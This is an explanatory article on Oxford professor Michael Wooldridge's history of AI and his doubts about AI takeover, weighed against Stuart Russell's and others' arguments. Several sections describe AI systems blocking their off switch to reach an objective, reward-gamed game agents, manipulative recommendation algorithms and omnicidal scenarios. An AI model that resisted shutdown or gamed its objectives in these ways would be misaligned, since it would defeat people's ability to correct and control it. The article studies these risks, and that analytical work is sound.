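# Michael Wooldridge on the history of AI and the risk of human extinction

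## Who is Michael Wooldridge, and what has he told the public about AI?

Michael Wooldridge (born 1966) is a British computer scientist, a professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Oxford and a frequent public speaker on the subject. He regards an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power over people and nobody can stop them, as implausible. The harms he thinks deserve attention are nearer and come mostly from what people do with AI. The Guardian put his view of a takeover in the headline of a May 2026 interview, and AInauten's *‘I don’t worry about a robot takeover’* summarises that interview.

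Wooldridge took his doctorate in Manchester in the early 1990s with a thesis on the logic of multi-agent systems, in which several agents, often with different goals, interact. He became a full professor at Liverpool in 1999 and moved to Oxford in 2012. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Michael Wooldridge FREng* describes him as one of the founders of the field of multi-agent systems and gives his present title as Ashall Professor of the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence. He has advised a House of Lords inquiry on the technology behind ChatGPT. The Royal Society awarded him its 2025 Michael Faraday Prize, which rewards the communication of science to the public, and elected him a Fellow in May 2026. His record explains why broadcasters and legislators ask for his views, but it doesn't settle the argument about extinction, since researchers with as many honours take the opposite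 view.

### Agents and conflicting goals

The publication that the Academy treats as defining for the field dates from his years as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, observed that researchers used the word "agent" widely without agreeing on its meaning, and worried that it would decay into noise. Their minimal definition is a computer system, usually software, with four properties:

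- Autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by people and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, beyond merely responding to events.

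In one example, Wooldridge and Jennings imagined a digital assistant that notices an email accepting its owner's conference paper (reactivity), starts looking into travel without being asked (pro-activeness), and queries databases on its own (autonomy). In a companion example, the assistant obtains a technical report after an electronic discussion with other people's assistants (social ability). Wooldridge and Jennings did not expect such software soon.

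The paper opens with a larger case, in which the air-traffic control systems of an invented country, Ruritania, fail in freak weather and the systems of neighbouring countries negotiate among themselves to deal with the flights. Suppose ten aircraft need somewhere to land and two neighbours have room. Each neighbour's system has the goal of keeping delays at its own airports short, so each does best if the other takes all ten, but if both hold out, the aircraft run low on fuel. The conflict arises because the systems have different goals, not because either is faulty or hostile. The designers need negotiation rules that lead the two to agree on a split, say five aircraft each. The problem would disappear under "benevolence", which Wooldridge and Jennings list among the attributes that researchers discuss. This is the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and so always try to do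 what anyone asks of them. Much of Wooldridge's own research concerns systems in which every agent looks after its own interests.

### The fear he rejects

ChatGPT, released in late 2022, gave the wider public a reason to care about AI. It runs on a large language model, a neural network loosely modelled on the brain's connected cells, which developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. In CapeTowner's *You're fired artificial intelligence could be turned into bosses from hell* (2023), Wooldridge calls 2023 the first year with "mass market, general purpose AI tools". "General purpose" means that one tool can do different kinds of tasks, such as drafting a letter and answering a history question. General AI would go further and be able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do.

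People who fear a takeover usually start from general AI. A machine as good as people at every intellectual task would be as good at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good concluded in the 1960s that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Later writers used the term "singularity" for the supposed point after which machines improve themselves so fast that people lose control of events. People also fear that a machine will be given a careless goal. In a lecture at Gresham College in London, Warner (2023), of the AI company Faculty, imagined asking a robot to fetch a coffee as quickly as possible. The robot smashed through the door on its way out, because the request mentioned speed and left out everything else that Warner cared about. A far more capable machine with a goal that careless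 could do far more damage, and it would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off, since it could not achieve its goal while off. On this view AI is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned of such a risk in 2014. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is among the most prominent people in the field to press for safe development, as Prospect noted when he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. His remedy, according to Chartable's *AI*, is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and will therefore let people switch them off.

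Wooldridge rejects the conclusion, partly because of the history of AI that he recounts in his 2020 book *The Road to Conscious Machines*. He explained AI to his largest audience in 2023.

### The Christmas Lectures of 2023

Wooldridge gave the Royal Institution's 2023 Christmas Lectures, three programmes of about an hour each called "The Truth about AI", which began on BBC Four on 26 December 2023. The Open University co-produced them, and its *Watch this year's Royal Institution Christmas Lectures* said the theatre audience would be all schoolchildren. Michael Faraday founded the lectures for young people in 1825, and the BBC has broadcast them every year since 1966. The University of Oxford's *2023 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures* says they are aimed at 11- to 17-year-olds and draw 3 million viewers a year.

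Wooldridge said he wanted to demystify AI. In BBC Science Focus' *‘Would you swear at ChatGPT if it had a head?’* he hoped to show that "there's nothing to be afraid of with AI", and compared parents' worries to the 1970s panic over pocket calculators. The Royal Institution was more guarded in its overview, describing the fears about AI as "some justified, others not", which fits the third lecture better.

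Ai-Da Robot's *Royal Institution Christmas Lectures* recounts that the first lecture, "How to Build an Intelligent Machine", began with Ai-Da, a humanoid robot that painted and talked with Wooldridge. This was a slightly odd choice, since Wooldridge had just told BBC Science Focus that nobody should present AI as if it were a human being. The audience then played a live version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which people question a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a machine or a person. Wooldridge said beforehand that he did not know how the game would turn out, and that until a couple of years earlier no program could realistically have passed.

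To explain learning, Wooldridge started with real neurons and moved on to artificial ones. An artificial neuron adds up the signals that reach it, each multiplied by a number called a weight, and sends out a signal if the total is high enough. Smith (2024), in *The Truth about AI*, describes how the lecture demonstrated this with liquid, which filled a set of containers and so activated a "neuron". The apparatus represented a small network that sorts things into classes. Learning consists of changing the weights. The network produces an answer for an example, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly so that the next answer is closer to the right one. The audience also watched drones being trained to recognise structures in the theatre and fly through them unaided.

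The lecture then turned to large language models, and Wooldridge had planned games to show how ChatGPT works. In Lab News' *Looking under the hood of AI*, he says that ChatGPT is "doing nothing more than predicting what you want to hear". He said it does not understand the world or a user's mood because it has experienced neither. He described it as a tool, "just like a calculator or a laptop", rather than a mind. His claim about prediction roughly matches how such models are trained. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use people's ratings to push it towards answers that people prefer. The claim does not settle how much a model must represent about the world to predict well.

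In 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings defended talk of a machine's "beliefs" and "desires" as a convenient shorthand for complicated systems. They borrowed the example of a light switch, which one could call a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want current. This description is coherent but useless, because everyone already understands how a switch works. In general, the more people know about a system, the less they need such language. That is close to what Wooldridge told the schoolchildren. But he and Jennings added that a mechanical explanation of a very complex system may be impractical even for someone who has the complete design. Large language models are such systems, since knowing that ChatGPT predicts text isn't enough to tell anyone what it will do next.

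In "My AI Life", the second lecture, Wooldridge used a dog to help explain reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward when things go well. Over many attempts it comes to favour whatever earned the reward, much as a dog learns to sit for a biscuit. The Royal Institution's *The Truth about AI 2/3* credits a dog called Freya, Sony's AI researchers, the makers of the racing game Gran Turismo, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program plays the board game Go. AI researchers used chess and Go to develop their methods, since both games have a clear score and losing does no harm. Wooldridge used the games to show how much programs can achieve with simple rewards. The same demonstration would also support the other side of the argument, because a dog or a program learns what the trainer rewards, which is not always what the trainer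 meant, as with Warner's coffee robot.

Much of the rest of that hour covered the benefits of AI, including tools for planning cancer treatment and monitoring Parkinson's disease. Members of the team behind AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, also took part. Wooldridge called AlphaFold the most striking medical example he had come across. The artist Eric Drass had the audience make a picture together with an image generator, which led to an argument about whether the picture's creator was the program, the person who gave the instruction, or the artists whose work the program had learned from.

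### The third lecture: dream or nightmare

The last programme, "The Future of AI: Dream or a Nightmare?", started with a ride in a driverless car. Wooldridge explained how the car perceives the road and improves the more it drives, another example of learning from data. The lecture then turned to risks, beginning with bias. A system that learns from examples does worst on whatever they leave out, so if the people who choose the examples mostly resemble one another, the system may work well mainly for people like them. The Royal Institution summarised the problem as how to avoid AI that favours those who resemble its creators. Wooldridge told Lab News that a machine free of human prejudice is only a dream.

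The Royal Institution's overview also listed machines that act as people's bosses. Wooldridge had told The Guardian in the summer that workplace AI could end up monitoring every email, offering continual feedback and perhaps deciding whom to fire. Early versions of such tools already existed, according to CapeTowner, and Wooldridge found them "very, very disturbing".

Fake news took up a larger share of the lecture. Algorithms that choose what people see online tend to offer more of what already holds their attention, and the lecture examined how this can create "echo chambers" that feed extreme views. Vian Bakir, a professor of journalism at Bangor University, joined Wooldridge for a section that lasted six minutes, according to Bangor University's *BBC/Royal Institution Christmas Lectures 2023 on AI*. Many countries were about to vote in 2024, and the producers had asked her to pick out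 the main issue for politics. In *The Truth about AI*, Bakir (2023) chose micro-targeting, which uses software to learn about users from the data they leave online. A campaign can then send each group a message that plays on its hopes and fears, timed for when the software rates them most persuadable. She granted that this can reach young adults and others who seldom vote. It does harm when the message is false, because only its targets see it, and journalists and political opponents do not know what to rebut or how many people have read it. Her leading example was Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, which used a Facebook advertising tool to find people who did not support him and send them material meant to keep them at home on election day. The reported targets were idealistic white liberals, young women and African Americans.

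That example dates from seven years before the lecture and did not involve a chatbot. It supports Wooldridge's claim that AI is already causing harm, but it also shows how much of the harm came from the campaign's intentions.

Wooldridge then demonstrated deepfakes, which are images, video or sound that AI has made or altered so that a real person appears to do or say something they never did. One question in the lecture was whether people can still trust what they see. According to Bakir, surveys in Britain, Germany and France had found that most respondents were concerned about how deepfakes and profiling might affect elections.

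Wooldridge then turned to human survival. He said in the lecture that super-intelligent AI might one day help with problems as large as climate change, but he asked what people should let AI control, and whether AI in charge of weapons could start a war by accident and so threaten humanity's survival. He was describing an extinction scenario to an audience of schoolchildren. It differs from the takeover story, in which a machine gains power that nobody meant to give it, because here a government gives the machine control of weapons and the machine then makes a mistake. Wooldridge had told Lab News that the third lecture would focus on human responsibility, and that a person who deploys an AI system that hurts people is at fault. The same interviewer asked whether people worry too much about what AI might become and too little about the humans in charge. "In short yes", he answered, and said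 that he worried about people using ChatGPT to do bad things, not about ChatGPT doing them. He did not think international rules were hopeless, and cited the agreements on land mines.

The two stories are less distinct than that answer implies. A weapons system that starts a war its owners did not want is already out of their control, if only for an hour, and it would matter little to the victims whether anyone had planned to give it power. Russell might have been expected to press this point. The Royal Institution's *The Truth about AI 3/3* credits him as one of ten contributors but does not describe his part. The credit shows that the programme included a leading advocate of the fear that Wooldridge rejects, but it is not evidence that the two debated it on air or that Russell endorsed the lecture's answer.

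The series ended with how people should treat machines and whether AI can ever truly be like us. Audience members had to say how they felt about someone kicking a robot dog. Wooldridge had told BBC Science Focus that he swears at his spreadsheet most days and sees nothing wrong with that, or with swearing at ChatGPT. But he thought most people would feel uncomfortable abusing a robot with a human head and eyes.

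## How does his history of AI lead him to doubt the singularity?

In *The Road to Conscious Machines*, Wooldridge tells the history of AI mainly as a series of ideas that did not work. Pelican published the book on 5 March 2020 (Hertford College, *Mythbusting guide to artificial intelligence published*, 2020), and a US edition, *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, followed in January 2021. The introduction describes the book as "the story of AI through failed ideas", and Krzanowski (2021), in *The road to conscious machines*, treats this focus as what sets it apart from other introductions. Researchers repeatedly found a method that did something new, expected it to lead to general AI, and ran into a difficulty that the early demonstrations had not revealed. Wooldridge concludes that the singularity is not close and may never come.

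### From Turing to the first AI winter

In the 1930s, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that follows exact instructions, and used it to prove that no such machine can settle every question in mathematics. In 1950 he proposed the imitation game, which gave researchers a definite goal. John McCarthy, then 28, named the field around 1955 in a funding request for a summer gathering of researchers. In a December 2023 lecture transcribed by VoiceTube (2023), Wooldridge said McCarthy thought one summer would be enough to solve the problem.

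The two decades that followed are often called AI's golden age. Researchers wrote programs that planned, solved puzzles and responded to typed English, such as SHRDLU, which moved simulated blocks around a simulated table. Most of these programs searched through possible sequences of actions, which was a weakness because *b* choices at each of *d* steps produce *b* to the power *d* sequences. Dunn (2021), in *The Road to Conscious Machines is an accessible and highly readable history*, gives the figures for chess. White has 20 opening moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 possible outcomes, and after five moves each the number of possible games exceeds 69 trillion. A program could in principle examine every game of chess, though it would never finish, so chess isn't one of the "incomputable" things that Dunn says fill reality.

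In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill reported on the state of AI in Britain. He was amazed that respected scientists were predicting all-purpose intelligence on a human scale by the early 1980s. Krzanowski thinks Lighthill was essentially right about the research of the time. Funding dried up in the mid-1970s, during the first "AI winter". Programmers kept using search once they had found ways to ignore most of the possibilities, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue used it to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

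### Expert systems and Cyc

The boom of the 1980s started from the slogan "knowledge is power". Researchers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as rules, such as "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect that infection". MYCIN, a Stanford program, used such rules to give advice on blood infections. These "expert systems" were meant to bring a specialist's judgement to any office that could afford a computer. They did well on narrow problems, but according to Krzanowski they failed miserably on simple common-sense questions.

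Doug Lenat thought the remedy for programs' lack of common sense was to write common sense down. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter everyday facts and the connections between them by hand. The program would then combine these entries to draw conclusions. For example, from the rules that people carry surfboards in order to surf, that surfing is a leisure activity, and that people at leisure are relaxing, it could infer that a man with a surfboard is relaxing. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to start learning on its own, an idea similar to the singularity but more modest.

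Cyc never got that far. At a demonstration in 1994, the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt saw it connect surfboards with relaxation but stumble over basic facts about food, cars and the sky. Curtis (2020), in *Can a machine think?*, sums up the book's diagnosis as patchy information and unpredictable answers. The patchiness explains the unpredictability, because a chain of reasoning fails if a single link is missing. Suppose Lenat's staff had entered nine in ten of the facts that a question might need. For a question that needs five facts, Cyc would have all five only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), and a user could not tell beforehand which questions those were. Adding more facts helps, but a list of common-sense facts is never complete, and Lenat's team was still adding to it 36 years after the project began.

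Wooldridge reports that computer scientists made a joke of the project, measuring bogus claims in micro-Lenats because nothing could be as bogus as a whole Lenat. He has since been kinder, and in an interview introduced by Bi, *The First 80 years of AI, and What Comes Next*, he presents most of the field's failures as ideas that came too early. Parts of the expert-systems work lasted, including the logic-based programming language Prolog and large structured stores of facts.

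### Robots, agents and neural networks

By the late 1980s the harshest critics came from inside the field. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to the "Blocks World", the simulated tabletop on which programs like SHRDLU operated, because it left out everything that makes moving real blocks hard, especially seeing them. He also objected that such machines observed the world, reasoned about what to do and then acted, without adjusting if something changed while they were reasoning. Brooks wanted robots that responded directly to their surroundings, with intelligence emerging from many simple behaviours. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt Engadget published in 2021, Wooldridge recalls that this felt like heresy to a student. A colleague described to him a shouting match between doctoral students from Stanford and MIT at a 1991 conference. Wooldridge also admits he wrote Blocks World papers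 himself.

Simple behaviours turned out to be hard to combine in large numbers, and nobody built anything like human reasoning from them. They did work in robot vacuum cleaners, and Brooks co-founded the company that makes the Roomba. Wooldridge's own field, agents, tried to keep the quick reactions and add goals and cooperation, which is why Wooldridge and Jennings included both reactivity and pro-activeness in their 1995 definition of an agent. Digital assistants such as Siri came out of this work, and better methods for reasoning under uncertainty helped robots to cope outdoors. In 2005, five vehicles from the 195 original contenders in a US government contest drove themselves across about 130 miles of desert. In *From the Golden Age to... Roombas*, Wooldridge compares that day to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk.

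Neural networks are the oldest idea in AI and the last to succeed. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed them in the 1940s. Researchers took them up in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, but dropped them both times. Training a useful network takes a lot of data and computing power, which were not available until this century. Networks began to recognise faces and tumours from about 2005, and progress became much faster after 2012, when researchers realised that graphics chips suited the arithmetic. DeepMind's programs then taught themselves to play video games and Go. Because Wooldridge saw little resemblance between Go and real life, he still thought in 2020 that general AI was nowhere near.

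The reviewers mostly liked the book. Dunn called it diligent and reassuring. Curtis found Wooldridge informative and entertaining, but doubted that someone so embedded in the research community could properly examine the moral problems facing people who only use AI. Krzanowski thought the technical appendices were elementary and the account of failures was excellent. All three wrote before ChatGPT was released, when it was easier to share the book's scepticism.

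### Do past failures justify doubt about the next forecast?

In 2025 the interviewer Johnathan Bi gave the shortest version of the inference. Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge*, explains that Wooldridge doubts this wave of AI will lead to the singularity partly because he has lived through so many similar cycles. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. After each breakthrough, prominent researchers forecast that machines would soon match people at everything.
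2. The forecasts failed, because success at a few tasks did not carry over to the rest.
3. Today's forecasts also follow a breakthrough, and also reason from a few impressive tasks to all of them.
4. So today's forecasts deserve doubt.
5. The singularity can't begin until there is a general AI to begin it, so it deserves at least as much doubt.

In his 2021 essay, Wooldridge writes that with "exhausting regularity" each approach proved to be of limited value or a dead end, and that he doubts deep learning alone will be enough. His book is blunter, with a section (Bi calls it a chapter) titled "The Singularity is Bullshit" that is aimed at Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who made the idea popular. According to Krzanowski, Wooldridge writes there that there is no chance of the singularity happening soon, if at all, a claim that is much less firm about the distant future.

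The induction is weak, because anything that has never happened before will have a record of failed forecasts until the day it happens. Wooldridge's comparison with Kitty Hawk shows the problem, since a historian writing in 1902 could have told the story of flight through failed ideas and wrongly concluded that the failures would continue. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of how much such a record can prove. It says that after *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success next time is 1 in *n* + 2. Counting the golden age, expert systems, Brooks's robots and the early neural networks as four failures gives the current wave one chance in six. The booms are too different from one another for that figure to mean much, but it shows that a short run of failures leaves the outcome uncertain and doesn't justify dismissing the possibility.

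The history itself raises another difficulty. Neural networks failed twice, then worked largely because more data and computing power had become available. If the earlier failures were ideas that came too early, as Wooldridge told Bi, then their failure is little evidence of what happens once the missing resources become available.

### Faster computers and better programs

The book also argues against Kurzweil's forecast, which relies on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. According to an unsigned review headed *Michael Wooldridge*, the book's answer is that software holds AI back, and software improves much more slowly than hardware.

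Search shows why this was a good reply for most of the field's history. A typical chess position offers about 35 moves, so looking two moves further ahead multiplies the number of lines to search by 35 times 35, which is more than a thousand. A computer a thousand times faster, searching every line, could therefore look less than two moves further ahead. Twenty years of Moore's law would add only about one extra move by each player. A faster computer would also have let Cyc answer sooner, but its answers would have been just as patchy.

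The reply works less well against neural networks, because they gain their abilities through training rather than from knowledge that people write down. Training uses computing power, so more hardware does yield something like better software, given enough data and a suitable network design. A sceptic can still object on other grounds. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not adequately supported. He asks whether self-improvement would speed up as much as the hypothesis requires, and neither past failed forecasts nor faster chips settle that question.

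Krzanowski prefers another of the book's arguments to either of these. Wooldridge writes that researchers "do not remotely understand what it is we want to create", and Krzanowski asks how anyone could replicate a thing without knowing what it is. OpenAI announced GPT-3 three months after the book came out, an answer to that question that neither of them expected.

### What GPT-3 changed

In December 2023 Wooldridge gave the year's last Turing Lecture, which the Royal Institution billed as "The future of generative AI". He called GPT-3 a step change, dramatically better than anything before it. The model had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and learned from about 500 billion words. He said a person reading a thousand words an hour would need more than a thousand years to get through them. At that rate, it would actually take about 57,000 years of reading without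 a break.

GPT-3's answers to a set of common-sense questions from the 1990s, the kind Lenat had wanted Cyc to answer, surprised Wooldridge. In one question, Dick is two inches taller than Harry but three inches shorter than Tom, and GPT-3 correctly put the difference between Tom and Harry at five inches. It also answered correctly that Tom cannot be taller than himself and that fish cannot run. It was wrong about whether two siblings can each be taller than the other, and it put north on the left of a map. Nobody had trained it on what "taller than" means, and Wooldridge described the ability to answer such questions as one "we didn't design it to have". So its builders gave a machine some common sense without having a theory of common sense. That does not show they could produce all of human intelligence the same way, but it means we can no longer assume that people must understand an ability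 before they can build a machine that has it.

Wooldridge reluctantly accepted the "bitter lesson" of Rich Sutton, a machine-learning researcher, that the big advances in AI came from adding much more data and computing power. As a scientist, he said, he would have preferred them to come from new ideas. He thought the brute-force approach was ugly and "probably" a passing phase. He also doubted that the transformer, the network design behind language models, was the key to general AI. He thought a machine that could do everything a person can, including loading a dishwasher, was not close, but that one that could do the purely mental tasks was "much closer" than four years earlier. He expected language models to call on specialist programs within a couple of years. He admitted that before June 2020 he had not taken general AI very seriously.

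When an audience member raised the singularity, Wooldridge was milder than he had been in his book. He said that researchers disagreed, that big obstacles remained, and that it was good sense to take the possibility seriously and think about how to reduce the danger. In the 2025 interview, he again called the story "deeply implausible".

### How the 2020 judgements have lasted

Curtis reports two testable judgements from the book. One was that machines could not understand a story well enough to answer questions about it, and the other was that they could not interpret what was really happening in a picture. Wooldridge himself gave up the claim about stories in the Turing Lecture, where he remarked in passing that the technology could now read books and answer questions.

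His view of what computers could do with pictures changed even sooner. By January 2021 Wooldridge was writing that they could caption pictures automatically and identify the main things in them. In the Turing Lecture he expected the next big development to be "multimodal" models, which handle images and sound as well as text. Chatbots have since commonly gained the ability to answer questions about uploaded photographs.

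The judgement about pictures is also out of date, though he was right that seeing would be hard. In the same lecture he showed a video in which a Tesla's screen displayed stop signs rushing towards the car. The signs were real, but a truck ahead was carrying them. Wooldridge attributed the mistake to training data that had never included such a load.

AI has also improved at mathematics since the book was published. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which matched the silver-medal standard. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each logical step. It is specialised, so it fits the book's picture of machines that do specific tasks very well. AlphaEvolve, which the same company announced in May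 2025, counts against the idea that software must wait for human inventors. It uses language models to write and improve programs, and it found new algorithms, including one for scheduling work in Google's data centres.

### The Faraday lecture and rational intelligence

In February 2026 Wooldridge gave a different reason for his scepticism. In his Faraday Prize lecture, "This is not the AI we were promised", he compared current systems with the old expectation that AI would be relentlessly logical. The abstract in the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026) describes these systems as remarkable but unable to tell what is true, "hopelessly inconsistent", unaware of the limits of their knowledge, and easily talked into fantasy. Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) adds that he contrasted their pattern matching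 with "algorithmic intelligence", in which a computer works out an exact and reliable answer to a well-defined problem. He insisted that he was not criticising AI.

GPT-3 had given an early example of the inconsistency when it got one question about the meaning of "taller than" right and another wrong. A system can be inconsistent even if it is usually right. If it has a 95% chance of being right on each of ten independent tries, it has only about a 60% chance of being right on all ten, by the same arithmetic that made Cyc unpredictable. Anyone who relies on such a system every day will see it fail.

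The contrast with algorithmic intelligence is less secure. AlphaProof is built around a neural network, yet its Olympiad proofs are exact answers to well-defined problems. Wooldridge could fairly reply that the certainty comes from Lean, the program that checks the proofs, which belongs to the logical tradition that his book describes as having faded. In 2023 he said it was still unclear whether combining neural networks with logic would work. In mathematics it now does, and a model's mistakes matter much less when another program can catch them, but no such program exists for most questions people ask chatbots.

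His remaining complaints are that the models revise their beliefs poorly and have no awareness of time or of the world around them. The Olympiad proofs don't test these abilities. A model can use a new fact within a conversation, but this doesn't change its weights. Mustoe, in *What has AI taught us over the last five years?*, takes the lecture to show that language models will never meet any test of intelligence. Wooldridge made a narrower point, and a machine can be very capable without a sense of time.

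## Why does he find an AI takeover implausible, and do his reasons hold?

Even if general AI is a long way off, it could still be dangerous when it arrives. Wooldridge has other reasons for finding a takeover implausible, some much better than others. He gave most of them in two interviews, in December 2023 and March 2025.

### The missing scenario

In an interview for the publisher Elsevier around the time of the Christmas Lectures, Wooldridge said that "nobody has ever given me a plausible scenario" in which AI threatens human existence (Evans, 2023, *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?*). Yet that same month he described one to schoolchildren, in which AI in charge of weapons starts a war by accident. Presumably he meant that nobody had explained how a machine would take power that people had not given it.

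Stuart Russell has an explanation, which he set out in an interview with the World Economic Forum after his Reith Lectures. With the reasoning about the off switch filled in, it goes like this:

1. Developers give an AI system a fixed objective, and it chooses the actions it expects to achieve that objective.
2. The objective leaves out things that people care about, because nobody can list them all.
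3. A more capable system finds more ways to reach the objective, including some that destroy what the developers left out.
4. The system will fail if people switch it off or change its objective, so stopping them becomes a step towards success.
5. If the system is better than people at the tasks that matter, it will manage to stop them.

In Russell's example, people ask a very capable machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds an efficient chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates over several hours. The designers could add oxygen to the objective beforehand, but then the reaction might poison the fish, so they would have to add the fish too, and then the seaweed. A human assistant doesn't need a complete list. Someone sent out for coffee who finds that it costs 13 euros will probably come back and ask, because they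 know they don't know how much the other person wants to spend.

A speaker on the Clearer Thinking podcast pointed out that an AI doesn't need a will to live to block its off switch. A robot sent for coffee would block it because its program selects the future in which the coffee arrives. The speaker had since found a simpler argument, that people would not press the switch anyway because too many companies' share prices depend on deploying AI widely.

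Russell's remedy, a machine that is unsure what people want, relies on a similar calculation. Suppose a machine estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance that it will leave the owner 10 points worse off. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average (6 minus 4), and switching itself off is worth nothing. Letting the owner decide is worth 6, since the owner will stop a bad plan and allow a good one. So the machine does best by leaving the switch alone. A machine that is certain its plan is worth 10 points gains nothing by deferring, and does worse if the owner sometimes switches it off by mistake. Russell and his colleagues study such cases mathematically as "assistance games". The protection weakens as the machine becomes surer of what people want, whether or not it is right, and it depends on owners recognising a bad plan.

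Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the original danger is far-fetched. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes his objection that engineers would have to be extremely talented to build such a robot and "extremely stupid and careless" to leave out obvious safeguards. But talented engineers do set objectives badly. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, describe a program that was meant to win a boat race in a video game but was rewarded for scoring points, so it steered in circles to collect them. Another program learned to pick up shields as protection against monsters and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Both mistakes were harmless, and neither program resisted correction. These examples support Russell's claim that objectives go wrong, but not his claim about the off switch.

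That claim is harder to establish. Bales and colleagues report several objections, including Ben Goertzel's point that we should consider the goals future systems will actually have, which developers will shape, rather than what would be useful for almost any imaginable goal. Eric Drexler argues that people can build advanced AI with no goals of the relevant kind. But companies want systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and it is hard to see how a system could do so without something that works like a goal. Bales and colleagues advise treating the arguments as "aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof", and Wooldridge asked only for plausibility.

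More detailed scenarios have also appeared since 2023. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* for people who hear the warnings and ask "But how?" They sort events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans into five categories, and argue that any such event must belong to at least one. They present their examples as possibilities that people can avoid, so the taxonomy is not evidence that any of them is likely. A sceptic who finds every example implausible ought to say which step in each one is implausible.

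### No mind behind the screen

In the Elsevier interview, Wooldridge gave one reason for his confidence. He said that anyone who looks "under the hood" of ChatGPT will see that it is not going to take over. He told Evans that people imagine a mind on the other side of the screen when there is only a statistical algorithm that does not think or consider. He still found words like "wants" convenient, as he had in 1995, but warned that people read too much into them.

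He argued this at greater length in the Turing Lecture that month, which VoiceTube transcribed. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had announced that the company's language model, LaMDA, was sentient. LaMDA had produced sentences saying it was aware of its existence and afraid of being turned off. Wooldridge thought Lemoine was wrong in more ways than he could list. He asked the audience to imagine going on holiday for two weeks in the middle of a conversation with ChatGPT. When they return, he said, the program has not been bored or wondered where they were, because it has only been waiting for the next message. He also applied the philosopher Thomas Nagel's test, that something is conscious if it is like something to be that thing. Wooldridge said it is not like anything to be ChatGPT, since it has never experienced the real world.

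Wooldridge's holiday example is a good reply to anyone who imagines that ChatGPT gets lonely, but it is weaker evidence about consciousness than he suggested. A person under general anaesthetic isn't wondering about anything either, yet can be conscious at other times, and the example doesn't show whether the program is conscious while it is producing an answer. He also told the audience that nobody understands how processes in the brain give rise to experience, which is a reason not to be certain about machines.

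He treated human consciousness as something that physical processes produce, and he did not argue that conscious machines are impossible in principle. He said only that AI researchers "don't know how to go about" building one and that he could not see why they would want to. The publisher's summary of his book *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, however, describes conscious, self-aware machines as the field's "somewhat ill-defined long-term aim".

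An AI wouldn't need to be conscious to take over, though, and both Bales and colleagues and Yampolskiy state that the argument doesn't assume consciousness. The system has to be good at choosing actions that bring about a result. Russell defines an agent as anything that acts on what it has perceived, which includes a thermostat, and none of the four properties in Wooldridge's own 1995 definition requires a mind.

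Social media is a less trivial example. Russell told the World Economic Forum that the algorithms that choose what people see have no information that human beings exist, since each user is only a history of clicks. In his group's mathematical models, an algorithm that maximises clicks over the long run learns to make people more predictable by changing their tastes. He admitted that the evidence from real platforms is only suggestive, because the companies keep the data to themselves. If the models are right, a program can manipulate people without having any information that they exist.

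Wooldridge's description of the software is also out of date. In 2023 ChatGPT did sit idle between messages, but that same year a program called Auto-GPT gave the model access to the internet and let it work through tasks. Such a program feeds the result of each action back into the model and prompts it for the next one, so it can keep working while its owner is on holiday. Wooldridge also said in the Turing Lecture that language models do no reasoning and simply make their best guess. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, many models have produced a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Whether or not this counts as thinking, it makes the models better at planning.

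The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to hold a view much like Wooldridge's. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls a conversation in January 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. Gowers's main argument then was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all. He now counts his old arguments among those that people think of first and that already have well-known rejoinders. He hasn't adopted Yudkowsky's view, and says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

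### Runaway self-improvement

In March 2025, Wooldridge told Bi that the singularity was "deeply implausible". He was talking about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Harris explains in *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper against the singularity hypothesis, that each round would leave the system better equipped for the next.

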